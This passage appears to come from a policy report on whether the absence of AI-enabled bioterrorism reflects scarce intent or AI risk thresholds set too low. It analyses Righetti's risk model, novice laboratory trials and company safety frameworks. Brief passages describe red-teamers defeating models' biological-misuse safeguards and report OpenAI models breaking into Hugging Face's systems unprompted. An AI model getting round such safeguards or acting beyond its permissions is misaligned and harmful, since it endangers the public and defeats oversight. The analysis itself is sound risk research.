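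The cases also over-represent careless people, since investigators found many of them through monitored chatbots, seized phones or an attack. Someone disciplined enough for a long biological project might keep it off a commercial chatbot, so these records would look much the same whether or not a few such people existed.

The time an attack takes to prepare also biases which plots become public first. Someone can plan a shooting or a vehicle attack within days, whereas a biological programme like Aum's takes years, so the first AI-assisted plots to become public were likely to be quick ones, whatever share of plotters had started on something slower.

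## How much of the absence can scarcity account for in numbers?

We can't tell from known plots how rare the wish to start an epidemic is. Another approach is to estimate each factor that a successful attack depends on and multiply the estimates. Luca Righetti did this for GovAI in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*.

His model covers attacks in which a lone actor (one to five people) builds a known virus and releases it, causing an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people. It excludes states, larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, and attacks with chemical weapons or anthrax. It can therefore help explain only the absence of this kind of attack.

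### Six factors and three groups

*expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × attempt rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic*

The first three factors give the number of people able to attack. Multiplying that number by the attempt rate gives the expected number of releases per year, and only some releases become epidemics.

Righetti estimates each factor separately for three groups worldwide, counting only people who could afford the equipment: about 150,000 with laboratory doctorates in biology, about 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science or a related subject, and about 200 million others.

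Laboratory success is the share of people who could make the virus if they had a working laboratory and no police were looking for them. Righetti puts it at 20% for people with doctorates, 1% for science graduates and 0.05% for the others. Some of the experts he interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their speciality, while others thought that most novices could succeed with online help. One of his sources was a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute, described in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The survey's median answers imply success rates of about 11% for people with doctorates and 1% for science graduates.

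These rates also depend on how soon people give up. Righetti estimates that among those who put in one month of effort, 32% would last three months, 8% a year and 4% two years. The survey's median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months' work and 7% after a year's. On the survey's figures, 63% of the successful graduates would have kept going for at least a year, although few people do. An AI model would have to make the work much quicker to have a large effect, because most novices would quit within six months.

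Operational success is the share of those capable people who would also solve the practical problems outside the laboratory and escape the police. The summary table labels these figures as the share who would be "caught or stopped", which would make people with doctorates the least likely to succeed. The body of the paper treats the same figures as success rates, and its results make sense only if they are.

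The table below gives Righetti's central estimates, with an arrow where they change in his AI case. The rows marked as arithmetic are products of those estimates.

| | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
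| Able people (arithmetic) | 19,500 → 39,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 26,000 → 520,000 |
| Attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of a release each year (arithmetic) | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.03% → 1.0% |

Able people total about 98,000 at baseline and 1.1 million in the AI case. Righetti's simulations, which drew each factor from a range of values, gave slightly lower medians of 89,000 and 981,000.

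### The AI case

The AI case depends on two test results that Righetti imagined for a future system. In a laboratory trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus within three months by ten percentage points. In a planning exercise, AI helps graduates write attack plans that expert judges rate 7 out of 9, or satisfactory. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study. The case also assumes that the model has no safeguards.

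People with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the yearly chance of a release at baseline, but only a fifth in the AI case. Most of the danger in the AI case comes from science graduates, because they outnumber people with doctorates by more than a hundred to one.

Righetti also assumes that some people would try because they knew AI had improved their odds, so he doubles the attempt rate for graduates and others. Without the doubling, AI would raise the chance of a release from about 0.8% a year to 3.4%, instead of 5.6%. Nearly half of the increase therefore comes from this assumption. The assumption is reasonable, but no data support the factor of two. One of Righetti's reviewers considered a similar change and rejected it as too speculative.

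### Where the attempt rates come from

Righetti counts a month of serious effort as an attempt. No one has measured how often people make such attempts, so he compares them with other rare events, which he calls reference classes.

The case histories suggest that about two science graduates in thirty years might have chosen an epidemic weapon. He divides these two cases by 200 million person-years to get a rate of 0.01 per million people a year. But his model has 20 million such graduates, which over thirty years would give up to 600 million person-years and a rate closer to 0.003 per million.

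The second class is other violence. Righetti assumes that people try to start epidemics about as often as Americans plot to kill their president. In the main text, the rate of such plots is 32 per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million. In the appendix, the same 32 plots since the Second World War give a rate of one per 400 million adults a year, or 0.0025 per million. The appendix is right if the comparison is with all American adults, because some 175 million adults over nearly eighty years make about 14 billion person-years. Unless the main text refers to a much smaller population, its figure is about thirty times too high.

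Righetti's rate for science graduates, 0.03 per million, lies between the two figures in the main text. If both figures were nearer 0.003, the obvious choice would be ten times lower, at the bottom of his 90% range of 0.003 to 0.3. His appendix gives a lower estimate, putting the chance that a given person seriously tries in a year at one in a billion, or 0.001 per million.

The true number of attempts may also be higher than the record shows. Righetti thinks databases miss many attempts, and his figures on persistence make that plausible, since two-thirds of those who start would have stopped within three months. If his main rates held for everyone in the three groups, about 2.6 people a year would seriously try. Over thirty years, about 18 of them would be science graduates, compared with about two in the case histories. So the rate for graduates is defensible only if about nine in ten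 attempts by graduates leave no public trace.

His other two classes set loose limits. The estimate from extremist beliefs, described earlier, gives a lower bound of at most 0.01 per million. He treats the survey answers, which ranged from 1 to 100 per million for biology doctorates, as an upper bound.

The figure of 0.3 per million for doctorates does not come directly from any of the classes. Righetti's reviewers disagreed about his decision to give experts a higher rate. Four thought people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalised, partly because they tend to be better off, and two thought the opposite.

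### The results

At baseline, the model gives a 0.15% chance each year of an epidemic started by a lone attacker, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. In the AI case the chance is 1.05%, with a range of 0.15% to 12.75%. The central figures are equivalent to about one epidemic every 670 years at baseline and one every 95 years with AI. Because the ranges overlap, one person who accepts the model could estimate a higher risk without AI than another estimates with it.

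Righetti puts expected deaths at 2,000 a year at baseline and 14,000 in the AI case. These are the middle results from his simulations. The average would be higher because a few simulated epidemics kill far more people than the rest.

Six specialists and five superforecasters (forecasters with unusually good records) reviewed the model in the spring of 2025. Their medians were a little lower, at 0.1% a year at baseline (0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% in the AI case (0.1% to 3.3%). The specialists alone gave 0.2% and 0.6%. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered, which probably drew their numbers towards his, so their agreement supports the model less than independent estimates would. Even so, some of their ranges for the same factor did not overlap.

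### What two quiet years can show

We can also use the model to calculate how surprising a quiet period would be. The arithmetic below uses Righetti's figures but doesn't appear in his paper.

He gives each release a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic. Dividing the yearly chance of an epidemic by 20% gives a yearly release rate of about 0.75% at baseline and 5% in the AI case. He also reports a 1% yearly chance of an attack at baseline, with a range of 0.1% to 8%. The table below applies the earlier formula for the chance of an empty period.

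| Assumption | Releases a year | Two years without a release | Two years without an epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.75% | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| AI case | 5% | 90% | 98% |
| AI case, with graduates as willing as biology doctorates | 19% | 68% | 93% |
| Upper bound of the AI case | 64% | 28% | 77% |

Suppose someone thought the baseline and the AI case were equally likely when Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025. After two years without a release, slightly longer than the time since then, they should still give the AI case a 48% chance. It would take about fifty years without a release to favour the baseline by ten to one.

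Years without a release are evidence against the highest estimates. At the model's upper bound of 12.75% a year for epidemics, there would be about 0.64 releases a year, and the chance of two years without one would be only 28%. Someone who began with even odds between the baseline and this upper bound should lower the probability of the upper bound from 50% to 22%.

But the 28% is probably too low. The simulations with the most epidemics would tend to be those in which releases often take off. If a release had a 40% chance of taking off, the upper end of Righetti's range, there would be only 0.32 releases a year and a 53% chance of two years without a release. The calculation also assumes that attackers had time to prepare, that safeguards stopped none of them and that somebody would notice every release. An epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths would be much harder to miss than a failed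 release like Aum's, but two years without such an epidemic would be likely even at the upper bound.

The third row tests Dario Amodei's worry that expertise and bad intentions seldom go together. Righetti assumes nearly the reverse, because in his model people with doctorates make attempts at ten times the rate of graduates. The average able person's chance of trying in a given year is about one in 13 million at baseline and falls to one in 20 million in the AI case, because AI adds mostly people from the less willing groups. If graduates were as willing as people with doctorates, the AI case would produce nearly four times as many releases, but two years without a release would still be more likely than not.

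Two years without a release would be unsurprising even if intent were more common than Righetti thinks. If each of the 981,000 able people in his AI case were as likely to release a virus as a pilot is to crash an airliner on purpose (one in three million a year, by his count), there would be one release every three years on average, and about an even chance of none in two years. For that chance to fall below 5%, the average attempt rate would have to exceed about one in 650,000 per able person a year. The quiet period is therefore evidence that intent isn't fairly common among able people, but it doesn't show whether intent is rare or extremely rare.

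### Other forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters, who had not seen Righetti's estimates. According to Righetti's appendix, their median answers to the closest questions were about 0.3% a year, rising to about 2% with the AI gain. Both are around twice his figures. He suggests the gap may come partly from laboratory accidents, which the survey's questions covered and his model does not. At 2% a year, the chance of two years without an epidemic would still be 96%, so the quiet period is no more informative under the survey's figures.

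The survey's answers about intent are hard to reconcile with those totals. The median specialist expected one in 100,000 people with biology doctorates to spend at least a month of 2026 trying to make an epidemic weapon. That is 10 per million, more than thirty times Righetti's rate. Combined with his other estimates, that rate implies that people with biology doctorates alone would cause a release about every five years and a 3.9% chance of an epidemic each year, more than ten times the 0.3% the survey gave for all sources. The specialists may have thought success much harder than he does, or they may not have checked their answers against each other. Righetti thinks some respondents misread the question about intent, and he gave their answers to it little weight. The total is probably a better guide to the specialists' opinion than the attempt rate is.

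### Correlated steps

Righetti built partly on 2020 work by Sandberg and Nelson, which *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* also uses to describe the steps in an attack. Treating an attack as a chain of steps greatly affects the numbers. In an invented example, an attack has five steps and a novice has a 30% chance of completing each, so the chance of completing all five is about 0.24%. Making one step certain with AI would raise the overall chance to only 0.8%, but raising the chance for every step to 60% would bring it to nearly 8%, about thirty times the original.

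Models that multiply the average success rates for each step can make attacks look too rare when the same people tend to succeed at every step. If one novice in a hundred were gifted enough to have an 80% chance at each step, about a third of those novices would complete all five. They alone would give the whole group a success rate of 0.33%, more than the 0.24% from multiplying the averages.

Righetti knew of the problem and raised his estimate of operational success, since anyone who had managed the laboratory work would probably be unusually capable. It is unclear how far he raised it, because the text adjusts the general success rate for novices from about 20% to 50%, but the accompanying table uses 26%. Using 50% would raise the baseline chance of a release from 0.8% to about 0.9% a year, and the AI case from 5.6% to nearly 10%. These changes are modest compared with the uncertainty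 about intent. He left operational success unchanged in the AI case, although one of its two test results concerns better planning, because he assumed that the help from AI would roughly cancel out the lower natural ability of the people it brought in.

Several reviewers doubted that operational success was a useful factor. One wrote that it was too closely tied to laboratory success to estimate separately.

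### How many people are able?

The two specialists Olvera consulted counted able Americans directly. Matt Sharkey's count, at most about 30,000, is close to the roughly 25,000 that Righetti's model implies. Righetti estimates 98,000 able people worldwide, and he multiplies American figures by about four to cover the world.

Michael Montague's count of 40 to 70 is several hundred times lower. He began with more people than Sharkey did, but assumed that one in ten had the special knowledge, one in ten laboratories had the right equipment, and one person in a hundred could work unsupervised for long enough. Together these assumptions remove all but one person in 10,000, and the assumption about unsupervised work has the largest effect.

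If Montague is right, perhaps 200 people in the world are able to carry out a release, and Righetti's attempt rate for people with doctorates would give one release in more than 15,000 years. Even if one in a thousand of these people tried each year, a rate some 3,000 times higher than Righetti's, the chance of two years without a release would be about 67%. Scarce intent would not be needed to explain the absence, because so few people could do it. With Sharkey's or Righetti's larger counts, the same one-in-a-thousand rate would mean dozens of releases a year, so the explanation would require a low attempt rate.

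AI would also change the two counts differently. Good advice might remove Montague's knowledge barrier, which would increase the number of able people already working in laboratories up to tenfold, but it would not give them equipment or an empty building. Righetti's AI case instead adds hundreds of thousands of graduates, most of whom would have to set up their own laboratories. Whether they could do so therefore matters at least as much as how well a model explains biology.

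### How much of the work scarcity does

On Righetti's baseline figures, about 220 million people could afford to try, but because of the difficulty only 98,000 of them, or about one in 2,300, could succeed. Only one able person in 13 million tries each year, so those 98,000 would produce fewer than one release per century. In the AI case, one person in 200 is able to attack and one able person in 20 million tries. In both cases, scarce intent reduces the number of attacks far more than difficulty does, and the gap is even larger if the appendix's lower attempt rate is correct.

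This doesn't independently confirm that intent is scarce, because Righetti put a low attempt rate into the model. His reference classes also reflect the deterrent effect of difficulty, since someone who dismissed an epidemic weapon as hopeless would never have entered the case histories. Some of what the model counts as scarce intent may therefore be people deterred by difficulty.

Righetti tested how expected deaths would change if science graduates made more attempts or succeeded more often. When he raised only their laboratory success rate, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When he raised only their attempt rate, to one per million, expected deaths stayed below 33,000. When he raised both, expected deaths exceeded 100,000. If people hold back mainly because the work is hard, an AI model that made it easier would raise both rates.

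## Can scarcity be told apart from thresholds set too low?

Difficulty can stop people from trying as well as from succeeding, so we can't tell from a count of attacks whether few people want mass casualties or the models are weaker than their labels imply. Records of attempts are more useful, because under the two explanations we would expect different numbers of people to try and different things to happen to them.

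| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence that would count for it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent is scarce | Few people try, even among those who could succeed | Trials in which novices succeed with AI, while police and AI companies find almost no serious projects |
| Capability is overstated | People try with AI's help and fail | Failed releases or abandoned laboratories where the attacker had followed a model's advice, and trials in which AI makes little difference |
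| Safeguards work | People try, and a refusal, ban or arrest stops them | Blocked users who turn out to have had supplies or a target, and attackers who succeed only with unprotected models |

Overstated capability can produce the same lack of attempts as scarce intent, because few would-be attackers will try if they know the work is still very hard. A lack of attempts therefore supports scarcity only if separate evidence shows that novices could succeed. Blocked attempts are also evidence of intent, since safeguards can only stop people who are trying. If a company blocked a hundred real attackers a year, intent would not be scarce.

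A threshold can be set too low in two ways. A developer might treat a harmless ability as dangerous, or it might describe a real danger but apply the label to models that don't pose it. Anthropic's CB-1 describes help for novices that few people would call harmless, so the dispute is mostly about whether current models can give it.

### Blocked attempts

Investigators have not publicly linked any of the AI-assisted plots described earlier to an attempt to start an epidemic, so there are no known failures of that kind to study. There are some blocked requests, but according to Enikos' Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis, the pathogen requests that Anthropic blocked in September 2026 appear to have come from state laboratories. If so, they are evidence about governments more than about lone attackers. Researchers there could probably also have found much of the information elsewhere,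 so the blocks may not have prevented anything.

Quite a few scientists think existing measures are sufficient, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026). But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested. Doing so is getting harder, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its experts needed ten minutes to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse on one model, and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

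Open-weight models offer a way to test whether safeguards are the main reason for the lack of attacks. If they are, misuse should begin to appear some time after open models reach the same level as protected ones, because anyone can cheaply remove an open model's safeguards. AISI estimates that open models are four to eight months behind the best protected models. On that estimate, open models as capable as Claude Opus 4 existed by early 2026. An attacker who started then would have had less than a year by December, so it is too early to draw a conclusion.

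### A laboratory trial with novices

The largest test of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released under its ASL-3 protections. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous questions, so those filters can't explain the result.

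Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no instructor and no written procedure. The study mainly tested whether they could complete three tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three.

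With so few successes, the trial was a weak test. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

The researchers therefore ran an additional, unplanned analysis that pooled all five of the trial's tasks in a Bayesian model. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and gave an 86% probability that AI helped at all. Other results also suggest a small benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step, and the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

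Luca Righetti, who was also a senior author of this trial, assumed in his AI case that AI would raise novices' success in such a trial by ten percentage points. The AI group did 1.4 points worse than the internet group, and a standard calculation from the published counts puts the true effect between a loss of about ten points and a gain of about seven. Mid-2025 models therefore probably fell short of the gain he assumed, though the comparison is imperfect because he had science graduates in mind and gave them three months. Active Site, which ran the trial, similarly concludes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

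The participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or hide from the police, as a real attacker would, and they practised the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through from start to finish. But an attacker could also work for longer than the trial's eight weeks and study in the evenings, which the trial's rules forbade.

### Hands-on skill or bad advice?

Many practitioners would have expected this result. Lentzos and colleagues argue that learning to handle pathogens, which people do by trial and error, is harder than obtaining them. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

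One of the trial's results does not fit this explanation. The researchers expected growing cells to be difficult because it relies on hands-on skill, yet 55% of the people without AI managed it. Far fewer assembled the DNA, which depends more on choosing the right pieces and materials.

Practitioners also disagree among themselves. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so would-be attackers' inexperience gives the public little protection. They write for a team at SecureBio with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

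The models' advice seems to have been another obstacle. SecureBio and RAND analyzed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, including about which DNA fragments to use (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). A participant who followed it would have failed even with perfect lab technique.

How much newer models would help depends on why the novices failed. Better advice would make little difference if the main problem was poor manual skill. If the main problem was wrong advice, the 2025 trial could already be out of date, since Rodriguez and colleagues show advice becoming more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. Both problems probably contributed. Novices also have to know what to ask. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and people who used the models more were not clearly better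 at growing cells.

### Tests of knowledge and planning

Results on written tests look much more alarming. OpenAI's o3 beat most of the virologists who took SecureBio's 2025 Virology Capabilities Test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists working within their own specialities. The scores are low partly because each question lists several statements and the test-taker has to pick out every correct one.

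This is strong evidence that models contain knowledge that used to take years to learn. It is weaker evidence about novices, because experts wrote the questions and had already identified the relevant details. As Hong and colleagues point out, a novice may not know which details to mention and may not notice when an answer is wrong.

Testing novices with models on written tasks addresses part of this problem. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, some with AI and some with the internet alone. Those with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite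 the safeguards.

One study found a large benefit and the other a small one, most likely because one set of tasks took place on a screen and the other in a laboratory, though the studies also measured success differently. Progress in AI can't explain the gap, because both studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.

AISI's results fall between the two. AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure compared with people who used only the internet. The success rate itself would have risen by a smaller factor. For example, a 2.7-fold rise, from 20% to 54%, would increase the odds 4.7-fold. AISI also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more did better, but it gave no success rates for these studies.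 Keener people may simply have both worked harder and asked the model more questions.

Later evaluations by developers have mostly tested planning. In a large study for Amazon, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with a little scientific training to plan attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. They sometimes rated the instructions in AI-assisted plans as highly as an expert's, but Gupta and colleagues could confirm a material improvement over ordinary internet searches only for radiological weapons. This suggests that instructions written with a model's help can match an expert's even when the model adds little to what people could find with a search engine.

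Before releasing its Beam model in November 2026, the AI company Reflection ran a small trial comparing plans novices made with Beam to plans made with Kimi K3, a model that was already available (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). This comparison can show whether releasing another model adds to the danger, but not how dangerous either model is. The differences were not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

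### What nobody has measured with 2026 models

No one has yet published a randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, and Reflection says that its trials are at an early stage. The best evidence that capability is overstated therefore concerns models from mid-2025. Newer models may be more dangerous, but the best evidence for this consists of written advice and plans. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis which found that current models can accurately guide a user through producing a live virus, but no one has measured whether a novice could follow that guidance.

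The trial also excluded people with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. Chan and colleagues think that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Science graduates account for most of the extra danger in Righetti's AI case, and a trial that found no benefit for beginners could miss a large benefit for graduates.

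### Cybercrime and fraud

Many people want to steal money or data, so cybercrime shows what happens when a large group of motivated people gains access to AI. The harm appeared quickly. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to fraudsters who had used AI-generated video to impersonate colleagues. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them.

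If scarcity is the explanation, we should expect this contrast. AI gave criminals new abilities, many of them already had a motive, and harm followed. If would-be bioterrorists were just as numerous and AI had given them similar help, we should know of some attempts by now.

But cybercrime and bioterrorism differ in more than motive. A hacker can try something, see it fail and try again within minutes, while a failed biology experiment can waste weeks. A model can also do much of a hacker's work by itself. According to AISI, the best models completed under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and about 50% two years later. Nothing comparable has happened in biology, where a person still has to do most of the physical work. AISI also found that models' safeguards were often much easier to defeat for other kinds of misuse than for biology, so would-be bioterrorists may have received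 less help than other criminals. The appearance of AI-enabled cybercrime but not bioterrorism is therefore weak evidence that few people want to carry out biological attacks, because different skills and stronger safeguards could also explain the difference.

Comparing different kinds of cyberattack controls for some of these differences. Many hackers have broken into hospitals and other essential services, usually for money, but nobody has publicly identified a cyberattack that killed people on the scale of September 11. People with similar skills have therefore chosen theft far more often than mass killing. This is stronger evidence that few people want mass casualties than the contrast with biology is, although killing many people with a computer may also be harder than stealing from them.

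Cybercrime also offers a much better record to learn from. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there is a huge sample of successful and failed cyberattacks, but fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. START counts slightly more, with 28 attacks and attempts since 1990, but either number is too small to show whether lack of knowledge is the main obstacle.

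Some harm on computers has not required a malicious person. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face on their own, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A shortage of people who want mass casualties would not protect against an AI system that took dangerous steps without being asked. This gap is theoretical for now, since there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, as Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* acknowledges.

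### Can scarcity excuse any threshold?

Scarcity can seem to explain away any absence of attacks. Suppose a developer announces that its model is dangerous and ten years pass without an attack. The developer can reply that nobody wanted to attack, and it could say the same after fifty years. The calculations in the previous section make the problem worse, because a low enough attempt rate is compatible with almost any period without an attack. If no evidence could count against a threshold, it would be useless for deciding when to act.

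People who doubt the danger can misuse scarcity in the same way. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, asks, "Exactly what existing terrorist groups have these lofty goals?" He also cites technical obstacles, such as the difficulty of obtaining the right strain and spreading it. Better AI models would weaken his technical objections but not his question about terrorist groups. That question also leaves out groups that don't exist yet, and in 1985 it would have left out Aum Shinrikyo.

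The best way to test whether intent is scarce is to look for attempts, which leave evidence. If intent is scarce, police should rarely find people working on mass-casualty weapons, and most users who ask AI systems alarming questions should turn out to be harmless. If investigators followed up several hundred suspicious accounts and found thirty people with laboratories and plans, that would be strong evidence against the scarcity explanation.

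The absence of publicly known attempts is stronger evidence of scarce intent when a larger share of attempts becomes public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that common intent would lead to 20 serious attempts a year and scarce intent to one. If one attempt in ten became public, the chance of hearing of none in eighteen months would be 5% with common intent and 86% with scarce intent, so hearing of none would be good evidence of scarcity. If only one in a hundred became public, the chances would be 74% and over 98%, so hearing of none would be very weak evidence.

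Nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth. The evidence of attempts is in company logs and police files, and companies don't always pass on what they find, so outsiders can't check the claim with public data. The reply therefore works in principle but is only partly convincing at present. Anyone who relies on the claim should say in advance how many attempts would change their mind.

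Warnings of attacks should also include probabilities. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times that he and his colleagues were "anticipating" a breakthrough in AI and biology within a year, and that another major hack or a real biological weapons incident was possible in the same period. He gave no probability, so if no biological incident occurs by September 2027, he can say he only called it possible. Nobody will be able to tell whether he overestimated capability, intent or neither.

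The original objection also overstates what scarcity would show. If few people want mass casualties, a decade without AI-enabled mass killing is weak evidence that a threshold is set too low, but it doesn't support the threshold either. A developer that cites scarcity still has to show that its model can do what the label implies.

### When both explanations are true

Intent can be scarce even when thresholds are set too low. Suppose a developer believes its model has made a million people able to build a weapon, but the real number is 10,000, and one able person in a million tries each year. The developer has overstated the danger a hundredfold, and intent is also scarce. There would be one attempt every hundred years on average. If a later model actually made a million people able, there would be one attempt a year, even though people were no more willing than before. Proof that the developer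 labeled the first model dangerous too early would therefore not show that it labeled the later model too early.

The laboratory trial suggests that the models of the summer of 2025 gave novices at most modest help, and the record of attempts suggests that few people were trying. Either could have been enough to make an attack unlikely, so we can't tell from the absence of one how much each contributed.

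The claim that a model would substantially improve a novice's chances is about what would happen if a novice tried, so it remains untested when nobody does. Airline pilots, for example, are able to crash their planes even in years when none of them does. A successful attack that clearly depended on AI would confirm the claim for at least one attacker. Years without attempts can't refute it, but laboratory trials can, because their participants try the work whether or not anyone outside the laboratory wants to. If a trial with 2026 models again found almost no difference between novices with and without AI, and had enough successes to detect one, the case that the thresholds were too low for novices would be much stronger, however many people wanted to attack.

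## How do existing thresholds and halt proposals treat intent?

Most published thresholds concern what would happen if somebody tried to build a weapon with a model's help. The companies describe the imagined attacker's education, money or team, and assume that such a person exists and wants to attack. Some texts also call for developers to estimate how likely harm is, which requires a view of how many people would try, but none of the company thresholds includes a figure for that.

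### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model is rated "High" in biology if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the assistance is compared with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the next level, "Critical", if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could do all the engineering work without a human.

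OpenAI lists the harm it fears beside each threshold. For the High threshold, the harm is a large increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of chemical or biological terrorism by non-state actors. That increase would happen only if some novices wanted to attack, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many do. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. None of these five criteria concerns motive, and a danger counts as plausible if there is an identifiable path from the model to the harm.

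A count of past attempts would be little help with the Critical level, because OpenAI reserves it for new kinds of threat "with no ready precedent". In a footnote, OpenAI adds that developers may need significant safeguards even against harms that have never happened.

Intent matters more directly when OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are good enough. One argument it accepts is "trust-based access", which means that the people who get the model will not use it to cause severe harm. OpenAI can make this judgement about particular customers without estimating how many members of the public are dangerous. For example, it could let a vetted vaccine laboratory use a model that it considered too dangerous for the public.

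OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. Its biological tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical definitions almost word for word. But here OpenAI also says that it estimates the "severity and probability of harm" from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. It gives no probabilities and does not explain how it would estimate the number of attempts. The evidence it lists includes outside research, monitoring after release and investigations of incidents, which could all reveal something about intent.

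### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

In a master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) collected the descriptions of CBRN and cyber attackers in twelve companies' policies as of April 2026. The descriptions vary widely. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker. Magic, a small developer, describes a malicious person with a talented computer science undergraduate's skills, who spends three months and a million dollars attacking critical infrastructure.

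The April 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy refers to "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree. For novel weapons, it refers to teams with moderate resources and expert support. These descriptions roughly match the CB-1 and CB-2 labels. The policy has no cyber threshold. As Anterola and colleagues point out, Anthropic had earlier put off defining one, and dropped the category in February 2026.

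Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes CBRN attackers as "low to medium resourced actors". Google also uses this assumption when deciding how well to guard a model against theft, because it thinks the people the model would help most are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal it. The assumption is about attackers' ability, and Google takes for granted that they want a weapon.

Google's cyber threshold differs in form from OpenAI's. A model crosses it by giving enough help with major cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". As in the earlier formulas, expected harm depends on the number of attempts, so the threshold implicitly includes intent.

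Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 11%, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. Each attempt would then cause 1,000 more expected deaths. With one attempt a year, the model adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, but with one attempt a century it adds only 10 a year. If "severe" meant at least 100 deaths a year, the model would cross an expected-harm threshold only in the first case. The frequency of attempts would not affect whether it crossed a threshold based only on the attacker's chance of success. Anterola and colleagues similarly conclude that a model could reach OpenAI's High level for cyber without reaching Google's threshold.

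Applying Google's wording strictly would require estimating the number of attacks. For cybercrime there are at least some data to start from, such as the 859,532 complaints the FBI received in 2024. Even so, Anterola and colleagues had to use their own illustrative guesses for the number of attacks and the chance of success when they calculated expected harm from AI.

For its first framework, in 2025, Meta started with a catastrophic outcome, such as many deaths from a biological weapon, and worked backwards to the scenarios that could produce it. The April 2026 version refers to small cells with low or moderate skills and to well-resourced groups of experts. Meta wants its tests to represent "competent, incentivized adversaries", according to Zhang. The word "incentivized" makes motive an explicit assumption, and Meta then examines what someone with a reason to attack could do.

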